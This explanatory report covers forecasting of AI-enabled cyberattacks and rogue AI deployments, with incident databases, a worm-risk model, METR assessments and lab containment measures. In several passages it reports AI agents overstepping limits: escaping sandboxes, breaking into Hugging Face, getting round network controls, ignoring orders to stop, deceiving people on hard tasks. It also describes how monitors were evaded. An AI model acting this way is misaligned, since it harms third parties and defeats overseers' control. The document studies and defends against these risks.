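Here *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better. If the event happened, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04, one of 50% scores 0.25, and one of 10% scores 0.81. Averaging scores over many questions helps distinguish forecasters who know something about the subject from those who only sound confident.

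Nobody can calculate such a score for the 2022 paper, because it contains no probabilities. It also gives few dates, and some were removed before publication. An early version said that the rise of AI in IT operations "will occur in 2021", while the journal version, published in June 2022, forecasts this rise "from 2021". The change may be ordinary editing, but it removed one of the few claims whose timing readers could have checked.

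The paper could have made its poisoning forecast scoreable by giving, say, a 30% probability that a national security agency would confirm a poisoning attack on a commercial security product by the end of 2024. Such a forecast would have been much easier to learn from, though harder to write. The paper is a reasonable survey of worries from 2021, but it isn't superforecasting in Tetlock's sense.

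### What the incident databases contain

Forecasters now have far more cases to work with than they had in 2016. The AI Incident Database, inspired by transport regulators' records of aviation and road accidents, is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports (Booth 2026, TIME), and human editors decide what goes in. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton 2026), written by one of those editors, describes the 148 records added between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. By September it had reached at least 1707.

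Only 11 of the 148 new records are in the group for AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. At least six of the 11 involve people who misused or tricked an AI system, for example to run a phishing scheme. The 11 also include the break-in at Hugging Face and an agent that tried to delete the emails of an AI safety director at Meta and carried on despite her orders to stop. Most of the other records are about fraud, fake political videos, invented legal citations, robotaxis and similar matters.

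The OECD's monitor is much larger because software compiles it from news articles. It showed about 19,533 incidents and hazards on 1 December 2026, up from about 16,358 in mid-July. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so, and the monitor uses the term broadly. Six of the first 17 entries for 1 December described no harm that had occurred. They included a former OpenAI researcher's warning that asset prices might collapse and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. In September, the monitor listed AI executives' pledges to slow down as a hazard.

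Some newer collections focus on agents. OpenAI publishes cases of misbehaviour by its own agents, and Anthropic has promised a regular process with clear criteria for what it reports. Academic collections include the 253 agent incidents that Wang and colleagues checked and partly rebuilt. Globaia publishes a sample drawn from several databases and news reports, which readers can filter by type of failure. These collections are more relevant to rogue AI systems than the general databases, but they are small, and their compilers chose which cases to include.

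### Why the trends mislead

The general databases show steep growth. According to Globaia, Stanford University's AI Index counted fewer than 100 incidents a year in the AI Incident Database until 2022, and 362 in 2025. It is tempting to extend that line into the future. But the number of recorded incidents depends on at least three things:

R = E × r × d

The number of recorded incidents is *R* = *E* × *r* × *d*, where *E* is the amount of AI use, *r* is the rate of incidents per use, and *d* is the share of incidents that someone notices, reports and enters in a database. If use triples, the rate halves and the recorded share doubles, the database shows three times as many incidents even though each use is half as likely to cause one. Only *R* is public. For agents, *E* would be the number of sessions, ideally broken down by how much access each agent had, but no database collects that.

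Reporting effort alone can change *d* substantially. The AI Incident Database added 101, 108, 109 and 148 records in successive quarters from August 2025. At least 15 of the last 148 were added because Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around an election in Kosovo and searched back through the local press, not because agents had become more capable. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

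Many of the records also describe old events. Of the first 120 or so records in the May to July list, only about a third describe incidents that happened in those three months, and one is dated 2020. Editors keep adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes, so recent years are undercounted at first. This may be why TechRound gives 346 incidents for 2025 and the AI Index gives 362, though both use the same database.

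Automatic collection doesn't depend on editors' choices, but it has other problems. The OECD's total fell from about 17,629 on 14 September to about 17,048 two days later, with no stated reason. Its software also splits single events into several entries and merges separate events into one. The Hugging Face break-in has at least three entries. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) appeared on 21 July, and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) followed a week later. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the break-in with a separate case. A base rate calculated from these entries would count the same break-in three times.

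The German case also shows how reporting lag and definitions can each change a count. OpenAI's agents posted more than 18,000 messages on DSEWiki, a programming site, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The AI Incident Database dates this to 24 May but only recorded it in September, so a count made in August would have missed it. OpenAI disputes that the activity was hacking. A forecaster counting "AI hacking incidents" would have to decide whether it was, while one counting unauthorised actions would probably include it either way.

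The databases are least complete for the cases that matter most here. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the AI Incident Database's records, people intentionally caused 51% of incidents, and only 2% of incidents happened before the system's release. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during testing, which outsiders rarely see, and the victims may not notice either. When Anthropic first contacted the organisations its models had broken into, neither of the two it could reach had detected the activity. If OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted the search, *d* for these cases might have stayed at zero.

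The apparent surge of mid-2026 is very hard to interpret because agents had become more capable and more numerous, and companies had also started looking for cases. OpenAI's list of cases more than tripled in about a month, but most of the cases were months old, so the list grew because OpenAI disclosed more. If companies stopped publishing cases, the count would fall even if the agents' behavior stayed the same.

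Whether a trend rises or falls can depend on the denominator. The OECD notes that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share reflects news coverage, and the number of articles about AI is a poor proxy for how much AI is used. Even so, someone could cite the falling share to argue that AI is becoming safer, as easily as someone else could cite the rising total to argue the opposite.

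Better incident records would help forecasters. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what reports should contain and what data companies should keep for investigators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, and considers voluntary reporting, thresholds for mandatory reporting, and the reporting of near misses. Near misses, such as the agent that almost got malicious code into a public software project, are especially useful because they are more common than disasters, so forecasters can estimate their rate sooner. But a new reporting duty would itself sharply increase the number of recorded incidents, and forecasters would need to start a new series from that date.

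Until then, the most trustworthy trends come from repeating the same test on successive models, because the tester controls *E* and *d*. For example, in Anthropic's simulated exercise, two newer models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5. This is decent evidence of improvement in that exercise, although Anthropic cautions that the newer models always said they believed the environment was simulated.

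## Forecasting from expert surveys, risk models and capability trends

Repeating a test shows how models are changing, but it doesn't give the probability of a disaster that has happened at most once. To estimate that probability, forecasters can break the event into steps and estimate the probability of each, ask well-informed people, or measure an ability that the event requires and extend its trend. Researchers have tried all three methods for AI and computer networks, and a few of the forecasts are old enough to check.

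### What the GovAI worm study asked

The most detailed attempt is the worm study by Halstead and Righetti, which also supplied the cost estimates for WannaCry and NotPetya. They asked how much more damage worms would do if AI made the hardest part of building one much easier, counting only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data.

They consider the hardest part to be an "elite exploit", which works without the victim clicking on anything, lets an attacker run code on a remote machine with at least administrator privileges, and is effective against more than 10 million systems. The evidence that this is the bottleneck is fairly good. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both appeared within three months of those exploits leaking publicly. The main one reportedly took the agency's analysts nearly a year to develop. Brokers pay between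 $1 million and $7 million for an exploit of this class, and the price would collapse if ordinary hackers could write them.

Halstead and Righetti concede that a worm might do similar damage without an elite exploit, for instance by combining several weaker ones or by changing its own code as it spreads. Their study excludes worms that change their code after release. This is a large omission for assessing rogue AI risk, because the adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues tested in their laboratory network is much more like those worms than like WannaCry.

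The survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked respondents to compare two scenarios. In one, AI stops improving. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 finds that 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers can write elite exploits with three months of full-time work and access to the best AI models. Respondents were asked to assume that these models had no safeguards and that anyone could download them.

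Halstead and Righetti invited 33 people to take part in their survey. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts replied. In the second, in December and January, all 13 superforecasters replied but only 4 experts did, so any "median expert" figure from that wave is based on four people's answers. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the evidence, which left out Halstead and Righetti's own estimates, and had no chance to discuss their answers. They were paid about $700 each on average. The experts were chosen because they were easy to reach, and some had commented on drafts of the study.

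### Capability, willingness and damage

The study's model sorts attackers into five groups, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each group *i*,

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is the probability that an attacker in the group could build such a worm within a year. Willingness is the probability that at least one of them would release it if they could. The chance of at least one attack in a year, *P*, and the expected damage from the first one are then

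P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

expected damage = P × D

where *D* is the damage a major worm would do. The model stops at the first attack because that attack might frighten people into improving their defences, or inspire imitators, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

The table uses Halstead and Righetti's middle estimates for a world where AI stops improving. The last column is the product of the two capability columns and the willingness column.

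| Group | Could write an elite exploit | Could do the rest of the work | Willingness | Chance of attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 0% | 1% | 99% | About 0% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Teams of ten experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| States such as the US, China and Russia | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

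Putting these into the formula gives

P = 1 − (0.99993 × 0.9992 × 0.9868 × 0.9715) ≈ 0.042

or about a 4% chance of a major worm each year. Halstead and Righetti think such a worm could do between $10 billion and $150 billion of damage today. The expected damage is therefore between about $420 million and $6.3 billion a year. (Their published results come from simulations that draw each value from a range, so they will not match this sum exactly.)

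Almost all of the risk in the table comes from states, which have the ability to attack but little reason to. AI matters in this model because it could give that ability to people who already have the will, such as lone hackers. If the second row's 0.1% became 25%, the chance of an attack by a lone professional would rise from almost nothing to 1.7%, and *P* would rise to 5.8%. If AI also helped with the rest of the work, so that the 8% became 50%, *P* would be about 14%. Halstead and Righetti think this extra help is likely, because writing exploits and writing worms both draw on general programming ability.

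The model treats each group as if it were one attacker, which can understate the risk. Suppose five professional hackers are willing to release a worm and each has an independent 2% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6%, but the formula gives 2% at most. Halstead and Righetti say that in retrospect a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

### What the survey found

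Halstead and Righetti use the model to estimate that the assumed AI capability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. The uncertainty is large. The top of each forecaster group's 90% confidence interval is between 10 and 100 times the bottom.

They also asked respondents for the overall risk directly, without the model.

| Estimate for 2026 | AI stops improving | Hackers get the assumed AI help | Increase |
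|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing $10 billion or more, median expert | About 12% | 41% | 3.5 times |
| The same, median superforecaster | About 5% | 15% | 3 times |
| Expected damage from all such worms, median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 times |
| The same, median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 times |

Halstead and Righetti summarise this as a roughly three- to fivefold rise in risk.

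The forecast increases in damage are more believable than the dollar amounts. Such worms caused about $1 billion of damage a year between 2009 and 2025, and Halstead and Righetti themselves call baseline totals ten times that size implausible. Small probabilities of extreme damage may partly explain the high totals. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in a year, which alone adds about $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected damage. Few people can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, but confusing the two here could change the estimate by billions of dollars.

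The respondents' answers are also not very consistent with each other. Putting the experts' median capability and willingness figures into the formula gives a 38% chance of a data-damaging worm each year, and the superforecasters' figures give 26%. Asked directly about a worm costing at least $10 billion, the same groups said about 12% and 5%. Some of the gap is reasonable because the formula includes worms that cause less damage, the two sets of answers come from different survey waves, and multiplying medians doesn't give the median of each respondent's own product. But the formula's results are three to five times the direct estimates, a gap about as large as the effect of AI that the survey was meant to measure.

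The estimates differed less on the size of the risk than on who poses it. Halstead and Righetti put the willingness of experienced ten-person teams at 4%, while the median expert put it at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. Anyone choosing which attackers to guard against would need to know which estimate is right.

### Safeguards and early access for defenders

The survey then asked how much two ways of releasing a powerful model would reduce the risk, compared with letting anyone download it without safeguards.

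Under the first policy, the developer keeps the model on its own computers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits, and defends it against attempts to bypass the refusals. Under the second, the public gets that restricted version while seven vetted organisations (Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three firms that find software flaws for a fee) get an unrestricted one. After four months the developer releases everything.

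The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would lower the risk of a worm causing over $10 billion of damage. Respondents disagreed a lot about how much, and some expected very little effect. Several said refusals would mainly stop less skilled hackers, since a capable group could evade the safeguards or steal the model. Others doubted that four months was long enough to repair so many flaws, or pointed out that the eventual release would give attackers the same tool anyway.

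The timing matters because AI can help attackers write exploits and defenders write patches, but it does less to get people to install those patches. Halstead and Righetti guess that for widely used software, 90% of installations happen within two weeks to three months of a patch appearing. If so, a flaw that defenders found and patched in the first month of a four-month head start would be fixed on most machines by the end, while one they found in the last week would still be open on many. They expect the greatest danger in the first three months after a release and a possible benefit to defenders after six to twelve months, as software that AI has already checked replaces older versions.

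Anthropic's first release of Claude Mythos, in April 2026, resembled the early-access policy. About 150 vetted organisations got the model for defensive work, but Anthropic had no plan to make it downloadable later.

### Replacing the human attacker

All of these figures are about people who decide to attack. The estimates of willingness are based on what hackers and governments have done before and on what deters them, such as prison, sanctions, or the risk of a worm spreading to an ally. None of that evidence applies to an AI system that starts spreading without being told to.

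Willingness is the term that would have to change. In its place, a forecaster would need the chance that at least one agent makes an attempt in a year,

w = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where *n* is the number of agent sessions and *q* is the chance of an attempt in each. With 100 million sessions a year, *w* is 1% if one session in ten billion leads to an attempt, 10% if one in a billion does, and 63% if one in a hundred million does. No laboratory test is anywhere near large enough to tell these three rates apart. The human version of the model at least has 17 costly worms behind its estimates.

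The capability term carries over better, since a model that can write elite exploits for a hacker can also write them when it acts alone. But an agent spreading by itself would also need somewhere to run its model. *D* might be larger if the agent could switch to a new flaw when people fixed the old one, or smaller if it had no reason to destroy data.

The estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion a year covers misuse, not the risk from rogue AI systems.

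### Means, motive and opportunity inside AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, along with private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR then judged the agents' means (what they were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the company's safeguards would let them succeed).

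METR's *Progress Report* (2026) draws on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, to assess whether AI agents have the means to carry out a rogue deployment. When progress was easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, such as recreating a complex program without seeing its code. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which a rogue deployment would need.

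METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies and its own tests, and rated each by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped and how much it had tried to hide this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case where an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. This evidence supports the argument from reward hacking more than the one from instrumental goals, although an agent that was good at hiding a long-term aim would produce the same evidence.

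On opportunity, the models needed to write out their reasoning in ordinary language to do hard tasks, which gave the companies something to monitor. The monitoring caught many cases of bad behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. An AI agent's written reasoning is the equivalent of those notes, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat monitors that read it.

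Overall, METR judged that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

Unlike the worm study, METR's finding includes no probabilities. "Plausibly" could mean a 5% chance or a 50% one, so two readers could accept the finding and still disagree tenfold about the risk. Its advantage is that METR directly examined what it was judging, at four companies, while respondents to the worm survey had to imagine it.

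METR acknowledges weaknesses in the arrangement. A company could have withdrawn silently any time before it approved the use of its private information. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not central to the assessment. It depends on good relations with the companies it assesses, and says that this affected its choices.

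METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months" and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. On 5 December, the front page of METR's website listed no second report.

METR has instead published narrower work on Anthropic, which does not replace a second assessment of four companies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's own account. METR had much better access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

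### Extending a trend

Measurements of ability come more often than assessments of risk, and they allow a simple kind of forecast. If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its value after time *t* is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

where h₀ is the starting value and *d* is the doubling time. If AI can do tasks 4 hours long today and that length doubles every 4 months, then after 16 months it can do tasks of 4 × 2⁴ = 64 hours.

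The best-known measure for forecasting from capability trends is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It doesn't measure how long the AI system works; agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The paper estimates the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and finds that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

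By the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026). Growth had also sped up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, and a LessWrong post from early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, gives tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

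These look like small disagreements. The table extends each of them from Claude Opus 4.5.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 52 hours |
| 4 months | 39 hours | 309 hours |
| 3.6 months | 48 hours | 483 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so after two years the slowest trend gives a bit more than one week of human work and the fastest gives three months.

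The first column should describe the best models of late 2026, but for much of the year nobody could tell which row was right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the tests contain too few tasks that long. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes much longer tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

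The UK's AI Security Institute has measured success on tests of self-replication, which is closer to the risk. Air and colleagues reported that the success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Another twelvefold rise would take it to an impossible 720%, but a forecaster can extrapolate the odds instead. The odds of success went from 19 to 1 against to 3 to 2 in favour, a rise of about 28 times, and another rise of that size would bring the success rate to about 98% by 2027. The tests would then be too easy to be informative, and agents would not necessarily succeed as often on a defended network.

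The trend should also speed up if AI helps to build better AI, because the doubling time *d* would shrink. If *d* were two months instead of four, the 4-hour horizon in the first example would reach 1,024 hours after 16 months.

There is now some evidence of this from inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report its findings, Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising, and AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. (This is Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, not John Halstead of the worm study.)

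Outsiders can't easily judge how firm the estimate is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. They can see the conclusion and the width of the range, but little else. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be read in more than one way. A one-off doubling of speed is also less than the runaway argument requires.

### Why task length is a weak guide to damage

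A longer time horizon makes some dangers more likely, because building a worm or running a hidden group of agents takes many steps, and an agent that loses track of its task after an hour will not manage either. But time horizon is a weaker guide to damage than people often assume.

The tasks are unusually tidy. They are mostly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. In the November update, METR tried some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

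*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates of task length with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates and the company figures measure rather different things, since the estimates were converted from general benchmark scores and the companies' tasks were not METR's. Still, the direction of the gap agrees with what METR has said about tidy tasks.

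How reassuring this is depends on whether the gap stays constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap holds and each doubling takes four months, real work would lag the tests by about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, in which case the lag would keep growing.

The 50% success rate is another problem, partly because it can conceal very uneven ability. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A 50% success rate is enough for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but a rogue deployment that must avoid any detectable mistake would need a rate closer to 99%, which METR says its tasks can't measure accurately.

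The biggest difficulty with using time horizons to forecast this risk is that damage does not require long tasks. Replit's agent deleted a customer's database with a few commands, and the Slammer worm was only 404 bytes long. An agent could also finish a month-long project without touching anything it shouldn't. Time horizon measures an agent's capability, but not its motives or whether the surrounding network would stop a harmful action.

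A forecaster could use the trend in task length as one input to the capability term in a model like Halstead and Righetti's. The forecaster can't infer from this trend alone that damage will grow at the same rate, because the model's other terms may not be growing at all.

### How dated forecasts have fared

Some of these forecasts included a date or a rough period. The table also includes the Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional scenario that branches from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's story of rapid AI progress.

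| Forecast | When made | What it said | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm survey, median superforecaster | Summer 2025 | Hackers get AI help with elite exploits in 2029 | Probably too late |
| Worm survey, median expert | Summer 2025 | The same, in 2031 | Probably too late, by more |
| Rogue Replication Timeline | 2025 | About 100,000 rogue AI instances by November 2026 | No sign of anything close |
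| *metr time horizons now 10x year* | Early 2026 | Growth in task length slows in 2026 or 2027 | No clear slowdown, but a year left |
| METR | May 2026 | Rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months | Some support, no repeat assessment |
| Ajeya Cotra of METR | August 2026 | A forecast for the next six months | Not due until February 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that could replace a company's human researchers, probably in 2027 | Not yet due |

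The survey's dates come from the summary of the worm study. The body of the study gives 2030 and 2032, but using those dates would not change the score.

Within a year, both median forecasts began to look too slow. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. A few months later, Mythos succeeded 181 times. Halstead and Righetti now call the forecasts conservative and find it hard to rule out that a downloadable version of Mythos without safeguards would meet their definition.

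They don't think anyone has met the definition yet, though. Expert teams with large budgets produced the exploits that Anthropic described, and none of those exploits had all the required features. The definition also requires a study of what moderately skilled hackers can do in three months. If nobody runs that study, the forecast can't be settled, however capable the models become. A question about the first public exploit with all the listed features would have been easier to score.

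The Rogue Replication Timeline has the merit of being specific enough to be proved wrong. The existence of a large hidden population is difficult to disprove, but 100,000 instances would use enough hardware to be difficult to hide. If each instance ran its own 500-gigabyte model, it would need seven data-centre graphics processors, or 700,000 in total. Sharing processors or using small models would greatly reduce that number, but someone would still have to pay for the electricity. By comparison, the agents that attacked Hugging Face numbered about 700 and ran on OpenAI's own computers, where staff could switch them off.

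The miss should not count too heavily against the scenario's author, who may have thought it fairly unlikely. Without a stated probability, we can't tell whether the forecast was bad or just unlucky. The miss does suggest that moving from self-copying in a laboratory to surviving on other people's hardware is harder than the scenario assumed, or that agents are less likely to attempt it.

METR's expectation is the hardest to score. Two months after METR published it, the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together for days, and agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems. This showed more ability than METR had attributed to agents in March, when it stressed that they were weak at strategy and stealth. But it isn't evidence of robustness in METR's sense, because nobody was trying hard to stop the agents for most of that time, and they did not prevent staff from ending the runs once staff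 decided to.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast because of METR's findings at Anthropic. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They calculate that AI is already speeding up research by about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Because this large revision is based on one heavily redacted assessment, it could easily reverse when the next one appears.

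Among the forecasts that have missed so far, people asked about a narrow technical ability expected it too late, while a scenario in which AI systems survive on their own placed this too early. Two or three cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but these errors are consistent with abilities growing faster than the opportunities and inclinations that turn them into damage.

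## Precautions for those who train and test AI systems

Damage requires capability, an inclination to overstep and an opportunity to do so. AI companies are unlikely to stop making models more capable, so most of their precautions target the other two. In Bouke's notation, better tasks and training lower *a*, the chance that an agent tries something out of scope, and isolation lowers *b*, the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. Monitoring can stop an action or end a run early.

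Much of the evidence comes from companies describing their own fixes. OpenAI published a four-part plan with its August report on the Hugging Face break-in. Sections headed "Changes made" include both finished work and work still under way.

| Part of the plan | Described as in place in August | Still under way in August |
|---|---|---|
| Security and containment | Virtual-machine sandboxes and two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work | Cutting other outbound connections, replacing shared services, automated security testing |
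| Monitoring | Monitors that read agents' reasoning during training and tests of leading models, with staff on call at all hours | Covering all work in which a model has tools, company-wide tools for halting tests |
| Training | Existing alignment methods, applied more widely | Thresholds for interrupting a training run, broader tests of models used only inside the company |
| Incident response | An existing plan for AI safety incidents | Rules on what staff must escalate and who can pause or end a run |

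Incident response was the least finished part, which is awkward because OpenAI's staff had noticed the agents' activity in June and let the run continue.

### Isolation

An agent under test should have no route to the internet unless the tester has deliberately provided one. When outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models for hacking ability, Anthropic now asks them to use a sandbox whose only external connection is to the model itself. They should keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox and check the set-up before every test. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

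This would almost certainly have prevented the four Claude break-ins, because those agents used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection. On 9 July, one of them gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, and OpenAI's network controls then blocked its attempt to reach the internet. The agent got past those controls by going through the shared software store.

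Several barriers are much better than one only if they don't fail together. Suppose, as an invented example, that two barriers each fail against 1% of determined agents. If the failures are independent, both fail against 0.01% of agents. If there is also a 0.5% chance that a flaw in a shared service lets an agent past both, the chance of escape rises to about 0.51%, and a third barrier that depends on the same service would hardly reduce it. OpenAI's new design therefore puts separate network controls on the sandbox and on the wider group of machines. The idea is sound, but the company's report gives no test results for it.

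Separate credentials for each run are another way to stop one failure from spreading. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login for the software store, and they used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. The same login later helped them gain administrator control. Separate logins limit what one agent can do with another's access and help investigators trace who did what, but they aren't enough by themselves. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work on 5 and 6 July, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July because the rebuilt store still let them leave traces that other agents could read.

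Hardening every system takes a lot of resources, and it is easy to miss something. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. It also blocked outbound traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. The effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the break-ins happened. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies have paused some training or delayed some releases, but neither is stopping.

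### Why agents still need some access

An agent completely sealed off from outside systems is safe but not very useful, because agents need to install software and look things up. Testers who want to know how an agent behaves on the internet also have to provide something like the internet.

In August, Anthropic still allowed internet access for tests that required it, if the testers could reliably detect and halt an agent that left its permitted scope. In October, the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on police, university and government websites, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Internet access is also no longer standard in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting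 incident* (2026).

A good reason to remove access instead of restricting it is that models can get around restrictions. In one group of the October cases, Anthropic found that Claude had got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. But a suspension that covers only evaluations leaves out other uses. The agent that avoided a state agency's database fee was working on a researcher's statistics project, and customers' agents routinely use live websites.

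Testers can compromise by giving agents a stored copy of the web. For high-risk work, OpenAI now allows only this kind of service, and only where a task needs it. The service has to be read-only. In May, agents used OpenAI's web cache, which was intended for controlled browsing, to create a repository and a relay on Hugging Face's site.

Isolation also makes test results harder to interpret. When Anthropic recreated its incidents in a simulation, in every run where a model did something severely harmful, it treated the systems or the people as fake. They were fake, so the runs may exaggerate what a model would do in a setting it believed was real. They could also understate the danger if a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

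Tests of hacking ability need isolation most, because testers can't keep the usual filters on. Anthropic found that the filters in its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The filters would also have blocked the exercises themselves, because the instructions alone triggered them.

### Better tasks

The case for removing impossible tasks is strong, since they seem to have led many of OpenAI's agents to turn to the message board. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every challenge has a solution.

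Testers can't easily tell an impossible task from a very hard one. If OpenAI dropped every task that no model had solved, it would probably lose some that could reveal a new ability. A solution worked out by the task's author would show that the task is possible, but producing one takes expert time. A task can also become impossible after the test has begun, as happened in two of the Claude incidents, so testers need to check the target before and throughout the run.

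Testers should also give the agent explicit instructions about what is forbidden. Anthropic recommends "You should not access the internet" over "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a factual claim, and if it is false, an agent that reaches the internet may conclude that it isn't the real one. An explicit prohibition worked in replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, but an agent that knows the rules may still break them, as several of OpenAI's agents did.

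An accepted way for an AI agent to give up on a task is easy to provide and appears effective. In Anthropic's replays, the research model always took a penalty-free exit when offered one just after its target had disappeared. Anthropic tested only one model at one point in one incident, and an agent trained to be very persistent might refuse the exit.

### Training

Developers can also train agents to give up when a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible. Anthropic adds such an obstacle to an ordinary training task and rewards the model only if it accepts failure and leaves the obstacle alone.

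Anthropic had a few such tasks ready when it was training Mythos 5, and made one version of the model with them and one without. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on safety tests, so the company chose that one. It now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic went back to a midpoint in the training of Mythos 5 and continued from there with a wider range of these tasks. It then scored the model's tendency to explain away evidence against its preferred action, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The average was 5.2 at the midpoint, 4.1 for the released model and 2.8 for the new version. This is some of the best evidence for any training measure here, because both versions were trained from the same midpoint.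 But an AI grader assigned the scores, and the scenarios were simulated.

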